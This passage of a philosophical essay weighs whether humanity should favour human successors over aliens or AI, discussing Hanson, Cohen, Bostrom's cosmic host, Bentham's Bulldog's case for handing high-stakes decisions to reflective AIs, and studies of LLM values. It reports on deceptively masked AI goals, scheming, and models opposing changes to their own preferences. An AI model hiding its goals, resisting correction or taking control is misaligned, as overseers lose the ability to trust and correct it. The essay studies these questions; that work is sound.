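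An appeal to rights doesn't require any loyalty to humans. An alien who had never met us could make it on our behalf, and it would apply equally to us if we set out to exterminate a peaceful civilisation. It also covers part of what Williams's managers do. He says they would change us painlessly, but not that they would ask first, and altering people's minds without their consent violates their liberty even if it doesn't hurt. A strict utilitarian can't use this answer, because she thinks a right gives way whenever breaking it would do enough good, so Williams's final question remains hard for her.

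### The same complaint in both directions

In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human crew judges one alien species and is judged by another. As they evolved, the Babyeaters had far more children than they could feed, and they still eat most of their children, who are fully conscious, because they regard this as the essence of goodness. The horrified humans consider stopping them by force. The Super Happy People, who got rid of their own pain long ago, are horrified that humans let their children suffer when they could prevent it.

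The Super Happies are by far the most powerful of the three species, and they propose to change all three. Humans would lose the capacity for pain, the Babyeaters would eat only babies that aren't yet conscious, and the other two species would adopt this milder custom as a concession. In one of Yudkowsky's two endings, humanity is changed. In the other, the crew blows up an inhabited star system to cut the route to the rest of humanity, killing billions of people so that everyone else can stay as they are.

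The novelist Peter Watts, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, calls the Babyeaters' civilisation "undeniably moral" and notes how hard the crew finds it to say why eating babies is wrong. The obvious reason is that the babies suffer, but the Super Happies can use the same reason against us. Loyalty to one's species gives us a reason to resist the Super Happies, but it gives the Babyeaters an equally good reason to resist us, and it gives us no reason to rescue their children. If the humans and the Babyeaters kept their distance, as Williams suggests incompatible species might, the Babyeaters would go on eating their children.

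One reader of the chapter *Three Worlds Decide* saw no reason to interfere with the Babyeaters, since we don't want to make lions eat vegetables. But the Babyeaters, unlike lions, could discuss their diet and give it up. It seems more promising to say that the suffering of Babyeater children and human children differs in degree, because being eaten alive is far worse than most of what human children go through. The Super Happies might not accept this, but it lets humans condemn the Babyeaters without claiming that no outsider may ever condemn humans.

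### Attachment to what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, illustrate his two versions of this bias. Suppose we could build a more beautiful Great Pyramid, but only by demolishing the old one. Cohen would see some reason to keep the old one, because it is a particular valuable thing that already exists. A worn-out dining table may have no such value, but a family might keep it because a grandfather made it or because they remember conversations around it.

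Cohen thought both reasons apply to humans, who are valuable creatures and are also us. He wouldn't want genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, perhaps not even envy, partly because they belong to the package we cherish. But he accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the bias, in which case we should make the change and still regret what we had lost.

Critics suspect that this is status quo bias, a preference for things merely because they already exist. One test is to imagine that artificial beings already ran the world and somebody proposed replacing them with humans. Cohen would presumably oppose the replacement. His view is therefore consistent, but his reason for keeping humans is no evidence that a human world is better.

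In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks how you would feel if you knew that you would live out your normal life but the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after your death. He expects that many people would lose heart, not only those doing cancer research or saving historic buildings. Much of what we value today seems to depend on our confidence that others will come after us.

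Those who come after us might not have to be human, though. A mathematician might be content if artificial minds understood her theorems and went on proving new ones, while someone who has spent her life handing down her village's songs might want human singers. Scheffler's case therefore supports the survival of whatever people are attached to, which differs from person to person. Pugh and colleagues report that Scheffler himself is sceptical about whether belonging to the same species can justify partiality.

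The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (2022), treats keeping humanity human as an axiom that we can't derive from other goals. He thinks it should be as central to long-term planning as avoiding extinction, partly because he expects our ethical views to become incommensurate with those of very different civilisations. He also thinks humanness is good in itself. He considers the world of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* a dystopia because its people, though drugs make them happy, are denied human relationships.

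Hoel makes "human" less vague by asking whether a future civilisation would still reflect something of Shakespeare's work and be able to appreciate it. He rejects futures in which a genetically engineered elite despises everyone else, machines without consciousness take over, or people merge into a single mind. In his preferred future, humans settle the galaxy and live past a hundred in good health. He admits it could also include racism, religious wars and even another holocaust. One reader replied that some human traits are the problem, especially our habit of caring more about a small inconvenience today than a catastrophe later. The reader suggested that we might save humanity by editing these traits out.

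Hoel's test protects a way of life rather than a species, and some artificial successors might continue that way of life better than some of our descendants would. Huxley's citizens are biologically human, but hardly any of them could make sense of Shakespeare, whose works their government bans. A conscious machine that grew up on human books might understand him very well.

### Whether this would excuse racism

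Williams argues that favouring humans differs from racism, even though a racist could also say that he is only taking his own side. He says that racists have seldom relied on the bare statement that somebody is black or white. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being", by contrast, seems to work as a reason without such support. For example, if we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without asking what they are like.

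Savulescu answered that this difference is an accident of history, since racists could treat race as a reason in itself. Williams had already conceded that the difference doesn't prove the human preference innocent. Savulescu also changed the example so that everyone in the building is permanently unconscious. We then feel much less need to rush in, which suggests that we were responding to people's minds all along.

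*Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, which Savulescu co-wrote, nevertheless allows a weak loyalty to humans. If a kindly alien with a mind like ours is in one room of the building and a permanently unconscious human is in another, the paper concludes that we must save the alien. If the human is conscious too, it seems permissible to choose the human. Pugh and colleagues suggest that this is because only humans share the history in which our species developed the abilities that set it apart from other animals. But people also defend nationalism by appealing to shared history, so this reason doesn't rule out every unpleasant kind of loyalty. Their account limits the damage by counting loyalty only after we have met our duties to conscious beings of every kind.

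Savulescu also calls species an arbitrary boundary. He imagines that half the people we know turn out to be made of silicon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that we would still think of them as human, because the everyday idea of a human being is wider than the biological one. The wider idea is a less arbitrary boundary, but it might also include some of the artificial successors that Williams's resisters would want to exclude.

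The essay *It's OK to be biased towards humans* argues more bluntly that preferring humans is a bias, but an acceptable one. Its author thinks racism is bad because it diminishes the dignity of other humans. The author would still welcome peaceful, artistic aliens, and mainly objects to reducing human worth to a single trait such as intelligence, because anything with more of that trait could then claim our place.

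Which group has the power probably matters more than any of these distinctions. Williams noticed that many people approve of group loyalty in weak groups and distrust it in dominant ones. Humans would be the weaker party if they faced his aliens, but they are the stronger party for as long as they control the machines they build. "We're on our own side" therefore sounds much worse when humans say it about machines they own.

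### Descendants who are strangers too

Robin Hanson doubts that the important difference is the one between humans and AIs. According to Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), Hanson argues that people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies that AIs would differ from future humans in either way, so he sees the extra fear as arbitrary loyalty to an in-group. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz describes Hanson as treating fears about AI as one case of a wider fear of the future and of changing values.

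Suppose each generation keeps 95 per cent of the previous one's values and never recovers the rest. After fifty generations only about 8 per cent of our values would be left, although every generation would have found the values of its parents and children familiar. If we accept that, Hanson can ask why we should be so frightened of an AI with the same 8 per cent.

In the discussion of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a critic mocked this as the view that since we can't guarantee our values will last, we should be fairly relaxed about machines murdering us within the decade. But Hanson expects AIs to start out somewhat like us, take over roles that humans used to fill and become strange only gradually. Still, the criticism shows that the two futures could reach the same place by very different routes, and that people alive now have a right not to be killed along the way.

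Hanson's critics also doubt that human values would drift so far. Human biology pushes strongly towards certain values, such as love of one's children, and an AI needn't share these biases. But this push limits the drift only while our descendants keep something like our biology.

Carlsmith finds Hanson's challenge uncomfortable even if Hanson is right about the facts. Someone who wants the future to have value, and who learns that future humans will waste it too, seems to have a reason to control those humans as well as AIs. Few people want to control their great-grandchildren. Williams's kind of loyalty may handle this problem better, because people can be loyal to descendants whose opinions would appal them. But if loyalty depends on descent rather than values, some people will want to count the minds we build as descendants too.

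### When nobody is forced

Shiller recommends a gradual replacement, in which humanity shrinks over generations while living alongside its artificial descendants. If each generation were half the size of the last, a population of eight billion would fall to about seven people in thirty generations, without anyone dying early.

Alexander would find replacement by AI easiest to accept if the AI had no wish to force it on us. Shiller's version violates no one's rights, provided that people are free to have children and keep the land and food they need. But those rights also protect anyone who declines, so AI would replace humanity completely only if every community chose it.

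Loyalty does not depend on anyone being harmed, so it still applies, but what it requires is less clear. Williams's resisters opposed aliens, whereas here they would be opposing other humans' decisions about their own families. *It's OK to be biased towards humans* says that if future humans are satisfied enough with an AI to entrust it with their future, the choice is theirs. Still, people can each choose sensibly and together bring about something none of them wanted, as when families leave a village one after another until the school closes. In that case, loyalty might justify persuading or paying people to have children, but hardly forcing them to.

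Cohen's bias towards what already exists is the most defensible of these reasons, because a valuable thing can be lost without anybody being wronged. But it isn't strong enough to rule out replacing humans. If we gave existing things a bonus of 20 per cent (an invented figure), a human future worth 100 would count as 120. An artificial future worth more than 120 would still count for more, and Shiller expects artificial lives to be much better than ours. The bias gives more support to keeping some human communities going, which Shiller allows and which would use very little of a universe this size.

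Gradual change also makes it less clear what we would be losing. No generation of Romans gave up Latin, but their descendants slowly came to speak Italian, Spanish and French. Someone who loves Latin can regret this without thinking anyone should have prevented it, and she may regret it less because people still read Virgil.

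## The view that other agents might judge value better than we do

Some changes in moral opinion, unlike the change from Latin to Italian, seem to correct earlier mistakes. If we still hold mistaken opinions, another civilisation could look strange to us because its members have given up theirs. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, mentions how hard it would be to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Even an intelligent priest would have to learn about a great many other things first. We might have similar difficulty seeing the point of the lattice.

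This view doesn't require moral realism. As Forethought suggests, someone can replace the correct moral view with the values she would hold after reflection. Either way, a world's strangeness is poor evidence that it is bad, though it isn't evidence that the world is good either, since people also build strange things because they are mistaken.

### Past mistakes

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), an essay written during a visit to Forethought, a blogger with the pen name Bentham's Bulldog argues from history. The essay quotes the philosopher Evan Williams, who doubts that any society other than ours has avoided systematic discrimination, unnecessary wars and routine torture. The blogger thinks it would be very suspicious if ours were the first to make no enormous moral mistake.

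That is a good reason to think we are wrong about something important, but it doesn't show who is right. Forethought points out that the same history shaped both our modern values and our opinion of them, so we would probably think values had improved however they had changed. Some of today's agreement also came from pressure. For example, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government, though its president said the decision came from a revelation.

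Morals have often improved because the victims protested, went on strike and persuaded others. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of this. Designers could also make digital minds that never complain. Our remaining mistakes may therefore mostly concern creatures that can't object. An outsider with no desire to eat chicken might notice one of these mistakes before we do, though it would presumably have biases of its own.

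### What evolution did to our values

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt a story from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have any good reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not those values were correct. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that our values are therefore very unlikely to match moral truths that hold independently of us.

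Dale and Saad ask what this means for people who want to build agents that share human values. If selection left us with unjustified biases, a machine that serves our preferences will serve those biases too. Suppose we decide that digital minds' preferences don't count, only because our ancestors never had a chance to cooperate with such minds. The decision would not be based on anything about digital minds themselves, yet a powerful machine could apply it everywhere.

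An agent that didn't share our values might avoid this mistake, but its values would have come from somewhere too. Natural selection would have shaped the values of evolved aliens, as it shaped ours. A machine would have gotten its values from trainers who are themselves products of natural selection, reason imperfectly and often influence others for reasons unrelated to truth. The debunking argument therefore gives us no reason to prefer another judge until somebody shows that its values have a more reliable source.

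If the argument discredited all our values, we couldn't solve the problem by telling a machine to follow the true moral theory, because our belief that it ought to do so would be just as suspect. More limited versions leave us some values to correct the others with. Philosophers have used them against egoism, the desire for retribution and favouritism towards humans. Even these versions could discredit values we should keep. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to reject favouritism towards one species because it comes from tribal instincts, and then rejects the importance of friends and family for the same reason.

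### Parfit's hope and Street's eccentrics

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. According to the summary that accompanies *Nietzsche and the hope of normative convergence*, he also argued that nothing matters if there are no objective truths about what we have reason to want and do. Permanent disagreement among ideal thinkers would make such truths harder to believe in, so the possibility of agreement was very important to him. If Parfit's claim about moral beliefs is right and holds for aliens too, we would come to approve of a sufficiently reflective alien civilisation if we reflected as well as its members had.

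Street's counterexamples are people she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. They know all the facts, make no errors in reasoning and have perfectly consistent values, but they want something bizarre or terrible. One is a version of the emperor Caligula who aims only to make others suffer. Another is Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Street defended him in a 2009 paper.

The case depends partly on whether the man minds the pain once Tuesday comes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, describes a version in which his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets having scheduled an agonising operation. His earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict. If he doesn't mind the pain even on the day, there is no such conflict, though we might wonder whether what he feels is still agony.

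Street, a constructivist, thinks moral facts depend on what follows from the attitudes agents already have, so an eccentric's reasons could differ from ours without either of us being mistaken. Suppose the lattice builders are eccentrics of this kind. Ten million years of philosophy would then give them a more consistent theory of lattices, but no insight we had reason to defer to.

Parfit could answer that Caligula fails to see a reason that other people's agony gives him. But if Caligula already reasons perfectly from everything he cares about, more reflection might never make him see it, and the two sides would still disagree. Nobody has met an ideally coherent eccentric, and they may be very rare, but if they are possible, information and consistency aren't enough to guarantee agreement.

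### How likely people are to agree

MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, think that even under fairly good conditions, most people with power are unlikely to come to share the right moral view and act on it.

People already agree about the value of things like health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Small differences in values can lead people to want very different worlds once technology lets them pursue those values much further. Someone who values only pleasure might aim for uniform bliss in which hardly any preferences remain, while someone who values satisfied preferences would want almost the opposite.

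If moral realism is true, Forethought expects the correct view to strike most people as weird or even alien. They might learn it and not care. If believing a moral truth automatically motivates people, they might avoid learning it, as some of us avoid lectures about giving to charity. Even if you suspected that years of earnest reflection would lead you to stop thinking your partner's interests deserved special weight, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

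If realism is false, the obstacle is that people would have to agree on too many choices: which experiences are best, how to trade those experiences against other goods, which arguments should persuade them, and how far reflection may take them from their original views. Nothing obvious would bring people with different starting points to the same answers.

Clever advisers may not help much, because people can choose advisers who accept their starting beliefs, as politicians do. Greater wealth might make people more generous once they have everything they want for themselves, but so far the effect looks weak. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires hold about 16 trillion dollars, which would yield 800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. It estimates that they give away about 50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return.

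On reflection, humans, aliens and AIs might all broadly agree, or there might be very little agreement, even among humans. Forethought considers either outcome more likely than the one many people assume, in which humans agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Shared human preferences seem too vague to lead all humans to exactly the same view. If humans did all reach the same view, the cause would probably have to be a feature of the world, such as the strength of the arguments or what good experiences are like, and it might persuade aliens too. On this reasoning, whether a judge thinks well matters more than whether it is human.

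The reasoning assumes that only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great. If the range were wide, rough agreement among humans might be enough to reach it, but a species with very different preferences could still miss it.

### What bargaining could recover

A civilisation could also do well even if only a few of its members saw what was good, if they could trade with the rest. A rich collector who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them, because most owners would rather have his money. Similarly, a minority who want distant galaxies full of happy minds could leave the Milky Way to everyone else. People with different aims can sometimes share the same resources, for example by creating people who are both blissful and wise.

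Trade is harder when two groups care about the same thing in incompatible ways. People who want the universe to worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Threats are a bigger danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Carrying out a few such threats could destroy much of a future's value, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness.

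Forethought works out what trade could achieve on its various views about whether value has a ceiling.

| Correct view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody can make such threats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling on the net total, with bad not counting much more than good | Mostly great future likely | Mostly great future likely |
| Ceiling on the net total, with bad counting much more than good | Unlikely | Trade could achieve it |
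| Good and bad totalled separately, with a ceiling on the good | Unlikely, and the future may be no better than nothing | Trade could achieve it |
| No ceiling | Uncertain at best | Still unlikely |

MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survived, the expected value of the future was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent because of these arguments, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after further analysis. The traders needn't be human. A civilisation of lattice lovers might satisfy its few wiser members fairly well, if they had something to sell and no single ruler had already taken everything.

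### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

Bentham's Bulldog concludes that humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that study moral arguments and revise their values in response. This could happen gradually if we gave political rights to digital minds, which would come to outnumber us. Bentham's Bulldog considers a world run on the right values far better than one that nobody steers, and doubts that humans would choose those values even if somebody told us what they were.

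The essay sets conditions that the AIs must meet before they take over most decisions. We should have strong evidence that they aren't scheming, either because they have behaved well when they could have misbehaved or because researchers can examine their motives directly. They should be good at philosophy and unwilling to fix their present values permanently, but steady enough to change them only for good reasons. They should be far more intelligent than we are. Finally, they should do well at smaller jobs, such as running a company, and then for a period advise humans who still make the final decisions.

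Agents that met all these conditions might still produce a world we disliked. An environmentalist may care about forests, and believe protecting them is the best thing she can do, without wanting to do whatever is best. If she learned that something else was better, she would keep protecting forests. Philosophers say she cares about the good *de re*, meaning the particular thing that she believes is good. Someone who would switch to the better cause cares about the good *de dicto*, meaning whatever turns out to be good. The AIs in the essay care about the good *de dicto*, and they might conclude that the universe is better without forests.

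Bentham's Bulldog gives five replies. The first is a deal in which humans run the solar system as they like and the AIs use the rest of space, which most people care little about. This would satisfy an environmentalist who loves Earth's forests, but not people who were horrified by what the AIs did elsewhere. For example, the AIs might decide that the best use of a galaxy is to fill it with an immense number of lives barely worth living, as total utilitarianism could recommend.

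The essay also compares the handover with what would happen without it. Humans left in charge might spread factory farming across the galaxy or neglect vast numbers of digital minds. Our values will also change beyond recognition unless somebody freezes them, which would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society. Hanson's argument about descendants who are strangers supports this reply. But someone who accepts that her town will change can still care what it changes into. Similarly, even if our values are bound to change, that doesn't make every unfamiliar outcome equally acceptable.

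Another reply is that we have reason to do now what we would want to do if we reflected more. Someone who would put down her drink if she learned it was poisoned already has reason to put it down. But she wants to stay alive throughout, and learning more only tells her how. Reflection might instead remove the environmentalist's love of forests. She can sensibly welcome advice about saving forests but refuse to adopt the values of a future self who has stopped caring about them. A realist will say that she ought to care about whatever is really good, but this won't persuade somebody who shares Street's view of where reasons come from.

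The last reply is that few people have this worry. Those who believe in moral facts usually want to follow them, and if there are no such facts, the AIs would instead pursue an improved compromise among human values. But Forethought suspects that most people would reject the idea of reflecting on the good in general, assume that it would leave their views unchanged, or find their more reflective selves undesirably alien. Elsewhere in the essay, Bentham's Bulldog also gives people's lack of interest in doing whatever is best as a reason not to leave humans in charge. If this is right, a great many people would dislike the result, whatever they believe about moral facts.

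### How to recognise a better judge

The case for deferring to another agent depends on whether we can tell a wiser judge from a persuasive but mistaken one. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that handing control to an AI after just any process of reflection could be disastrous, and proposes that we first make sure the AIs are good at philosophy, perhaps by surveying professional philosophers or designing tests, and then ask them whether their conclusions are objectively true.

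The essay compares a human veto over such AIs to letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. But a beginner who can't follow Carlsen's moves still knows he is better because he wins, and moral philosophy has no comparable test. Philosophers can check an AI's logic and whether it has answered the obvious objections. However, they may reject the insight they were looking for if they mark the AI down for conclusions they find repellent, or choose a skilled sophist if they reward it for being convincing.

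Suppose that one in ten of the strange moral proposals we hear is right, and that an AI judge approves 90 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 proposals, it will approve 9 that are right and 27 that are wrong, so its approval leaves only a 25 per cent chance that a proposal is right. If three such judges make their mistakes independently and all approve, the chance rises to 75 per cent. If they all make the same mistakes, it stays at 25. (The figures are only for illustration, since nobody could measure these error rates without already knowing the right answers.)

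Agreement among several judges is therefore useful only if they don't share faults. To stop any one company from seizing power, Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring the leading companies' AIs to agree before acting. This could also catch some moral errors, but the companies train their AIs on much of the same human writing.

Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs with deliberately different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. They describe a test in which three copies of the language model GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in moral rules and a defender of common sense. The testers show them made-up evidence that evolution, rather than any moral fact, explains why humans think early death is bad, then ask whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. If the parliament requires consensus, a single vote against is enough to prevent the killing.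 But three copies of the same model may have the same weaknesses, so passing would be more reassuring if the members had different designs and training.

Dale and Saad would rather have AIs change their values too little than too much, because somebody can correct a missed improvement later but perhaps not a catastrophe. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from many mistakes but not a fatal one. This caution is sensible for drastic and irreversible steps, but if the way we treat chickens is a mistake, more chickens will suffer while we are slow to correct it. Bentham's Bulldog also wants any early handover to be reversible, with a legal process for humans to take back control.

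### The cosmic host

Civilisations that arose separately would be more independent judges than machines trained on the same books, although those that evolved might share some distortions in judgment from natural selection. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that such civilisations may already have norms that apply to us. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could be galaxy-spanning civilisations, superintelligent machines, gods, or the operators of a simulation we live in. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite or at least large enough to contain many advanced civilisations.

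The host's members might have reached similar values by becoming wiser, or because advanced technology pushes societies in the same direction. They might also cooperate without sharing values, by predicting one another's choices as Finnveden's distant agents do. Bostrom says we would have a selfish reason to respect any resulting norms, since the host might treat us according to how we behaved. He also gives several possible moral reasons. The norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality is. Or we might owe them the kind of respect we owe fellow passengers in a sleeping compartment who all want the window open. And if moral truth is independent of what anybody wants, the host may know more about it, since its members surpass us in nearly every other kind of knowledge.

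This last reason is in tension with Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which allows a superb planner to fail to recognize moral facts. The host's members also belong to it because their preferences dominate, and conquerors on Earth have often dominated without being wise. The passengers deserve consideration even if they are wrong about the benefits of fresh air, so their claim doesn't depend on wisdom. A claim like theirs would give us some reason not to disturb the lattice, but hardly a reason to help the builders convert an inhabited planet.

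Bostrom thinks we should try to ensure that any superintelligence we build becomes a good cosmic citizen, one that cooperates with the host and contributes to its community. It might keep some resources for its own purposes, but how much it kept, and how much say it had in the rules, would depend on the cosmic order rather than on what seemed fair to us. A vote for each person, each civilisation or each unit of energy would give very different results.

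*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligent machines would want, whether aliens would expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. We have also received no message from any host. Bostrom suggests imagining how moral questions might look to observers with a different evolutionary history, and perhaps reserving some resources until we hear from the host or know nearly as much as it does. Until then, we would be deferring to our own guesses about what wiser beings think, and our present values would heavily influence those guesses.

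## How different the values of other agents are likely to be

Evidence can improve some of those guesses. Biologists know a good deal about why animals care for some things and not others, and researchers can question AI systems and watch how they behave. Their findings bear on several of the positions described above. Soares's ranking depends on evolved aliens resembling us more than machines do, and Barnett and Shah disagree about how closely AIs' values would be connected with ours.

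### What natural selection would favour

Care for relatives is probably the human value most likely to exist elsewhere. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when

r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so giving up one offspring pays only if the sibling gains more than two. This should hold on any planet where offspring inherit their parents' traits.

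Relatedness, r, however, depends on how a species breeds. Among clones it is 1, so each might value another's life as much as its own. If the young drift away on ocean currents and settle among strangers, r between neighbours is close to zero, and kin selection won't favour caring for them. Evolution would have produced both species, but we would probably like one much more than the other.

Returning favours makes sense for many species too. Suppose I lose 1 by helping you, you gain 3, and you will help me in turn if we meet again. On average, I then gain by helping you if the chance of another meeting is more than one in three. Long-lived animals that recognise one another and stay in the same group will often meet this condition. But the argument applies only to those who can return the favour, so it gives a powerful civilisation no reason to be kind to a helpless one. Humans are sometimes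 kind to creatures that can't repay them, which may be a lucky side effect of how our sympathy works.

Curiosity also helps any animal whose surroundings keep changing. Crows and apes both explore and play, although their lineages separated more than 300 million years ago. If Yudkowsky is right about where our love of novelty came from, aliens could easily have it too.

Other human values look more like accidents. Lasting love between parents may depend on having children who stay helpless for years, and nobody knows whether music had to appear. Most octopuses live alone, and a typical mother guards her eggs and dies at about the time they hatch. Intelligent descendants of octopuses might be very curious but see little point in friendship. But a solitary species would struggle to build spacecraft, so the civilisations we might meet have probably learned to cooperate somehow.

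### Sixty societies and one lineage

Human societies offer a partial test of whether cooperation produces similar morals. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) starts from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living together. It uses game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting what others already possess. It then examines what people in 60 societies thought of these behaviours, using ethnographic accounts from more than 600 sources, according to Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*. Almost without exception, people thought them good. In a summary for ProSocial World (2018), Curry concluded that there is a common core of universal moral principles.

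People can share these principles and still disagree about which matters most. One society may expect a judge to favour his brother and another may punish him for it, though both value family and fairness. The study also looked only for cooperative morals, so it can't show how much of morality comes from other sources.

Valuing cooperation also doesn't mean extending it to everyone. An earlier survey that Curry and colleagues list in their supplement rated people's loyalty to their local community as at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies (93 per cent), but their loyalty to the wider society as at least moderate in only 60 of 84 (71 per cent). If people are less loyal to their wider society than to their local community, loyalty could easily be absent between species.

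The larger difficulty is that the 60 societies amount to a single trial rather than 60 independent ones, because all their members descend from the same ancestors, who already lived in groups and raised slow-growing children. Game theory gives us some reason to expect similar morals in other species that face similar problems, but a species' problems depend on its biology. Yudkowsky's fictional Babyeaters, for example, cooperate very well but eat their children.

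### Two predictions about AI

AI developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. Barnett expects training on human writing to give these models values fairly close to ours. Others expect the resemblance to be superficial, because a model could learn to produce whatever its trainers reward while aiming at something else. Such a model would stop pretending once it had enough power. A popular meme depicts it as a "shoggoth", a shapeless monster, wearing a mask.

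Good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence about which of these predictions is right. If a system with humanlike values and a skilled imitator would each pass 98 per cent of ordinary tests, seeing a system pass a thousand of them does not change the odds that it is the imitator. It therefore matters whether evidence concerns what a system says it prefers, what it does when tested, or what it would do if unconstrained.

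### What models say they value

The values a model expresses depend on the text it was trained on. *The Economist* gave 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs. According to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), most of the models gave answers that were more secular and put more weight on personal freedom than those of people in even the most secular and liberal countries. Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, answered that God was extremely important and that it was very proud to be a British citizen.

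If models have humanlike values, we have to ask whose values theirs resemble. *The Economist* also described research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who put political questions to models in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its language favoured its government. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that the Western tilt appears in Chinese models too.

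Later training also matters. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) compared eight models with 5,171 adults on a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. On average, the models scored below the human mean on all four scales. The paper also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The version trained only to predict text scored within the human range on three scales and just below it on the fourth. The version with further training scored significantly lower on "good", "safe" and "alive".

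This fits Barnett's claim about human writing, but suggests that developers can then move a model away from typical human views. The evidence comes from only one pair of models, though, and concerns a belief rather than a goal. A kind person and a cruel one could both believe that the world is dangerous.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's preferences form a coherent scale. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, answering only "A" or "B". They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 per cent of triples.

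Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time. This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. Those models' preferences were also more alike, which the researchers think is probably because the models had learned from much of the same text.

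In some alarming results, OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own well-being more than that of a middle-class American. More capable models were less in favour of gaining power by coercion, but more opposed to changes in their own preferences.

An exchange rate of ten to one could mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that it hardly responds to the number of people saved. The researchers assumed that the utility of saving N people from a country is a × ln(N) + b, where a measures how much the number of people matters and b how much the country does. As an invented example, suppose a is the same for both countries and b is 0.23 higher for Japan. If a is 1, one Japanese life is worth about 1.26 American lives. If a is only 0.1, the same small difference in b makes it worth about 10.

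### How much the question matters

The form of the question may also have produced some of the bias. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries. When they gave it a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When they added a neutral answer, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

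Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the layout, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, this often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries in the human data. We can therefore learn very little from small differences between a model and a human population. A difference as large as Talkie's is harder to explain by layout, since we would expect it from the books of the time.

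Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct their answers to suit the question. But Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny any preference between countries when asked outright. Someone who thinks models mask their real preferences could say that developers taught it to answer "no preference". More surveys won't settle this, because a model that masks its preferences and a model that constructs its answers could each either state a preference or deny having one. In *AI Values Dashboard*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) have since reported clear differences in which people, companies and countries AIs favour.

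### What models do when tested

A model's choices in particular cases may not match the values it states. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 written dilemmas and compared the two using a correlation that is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

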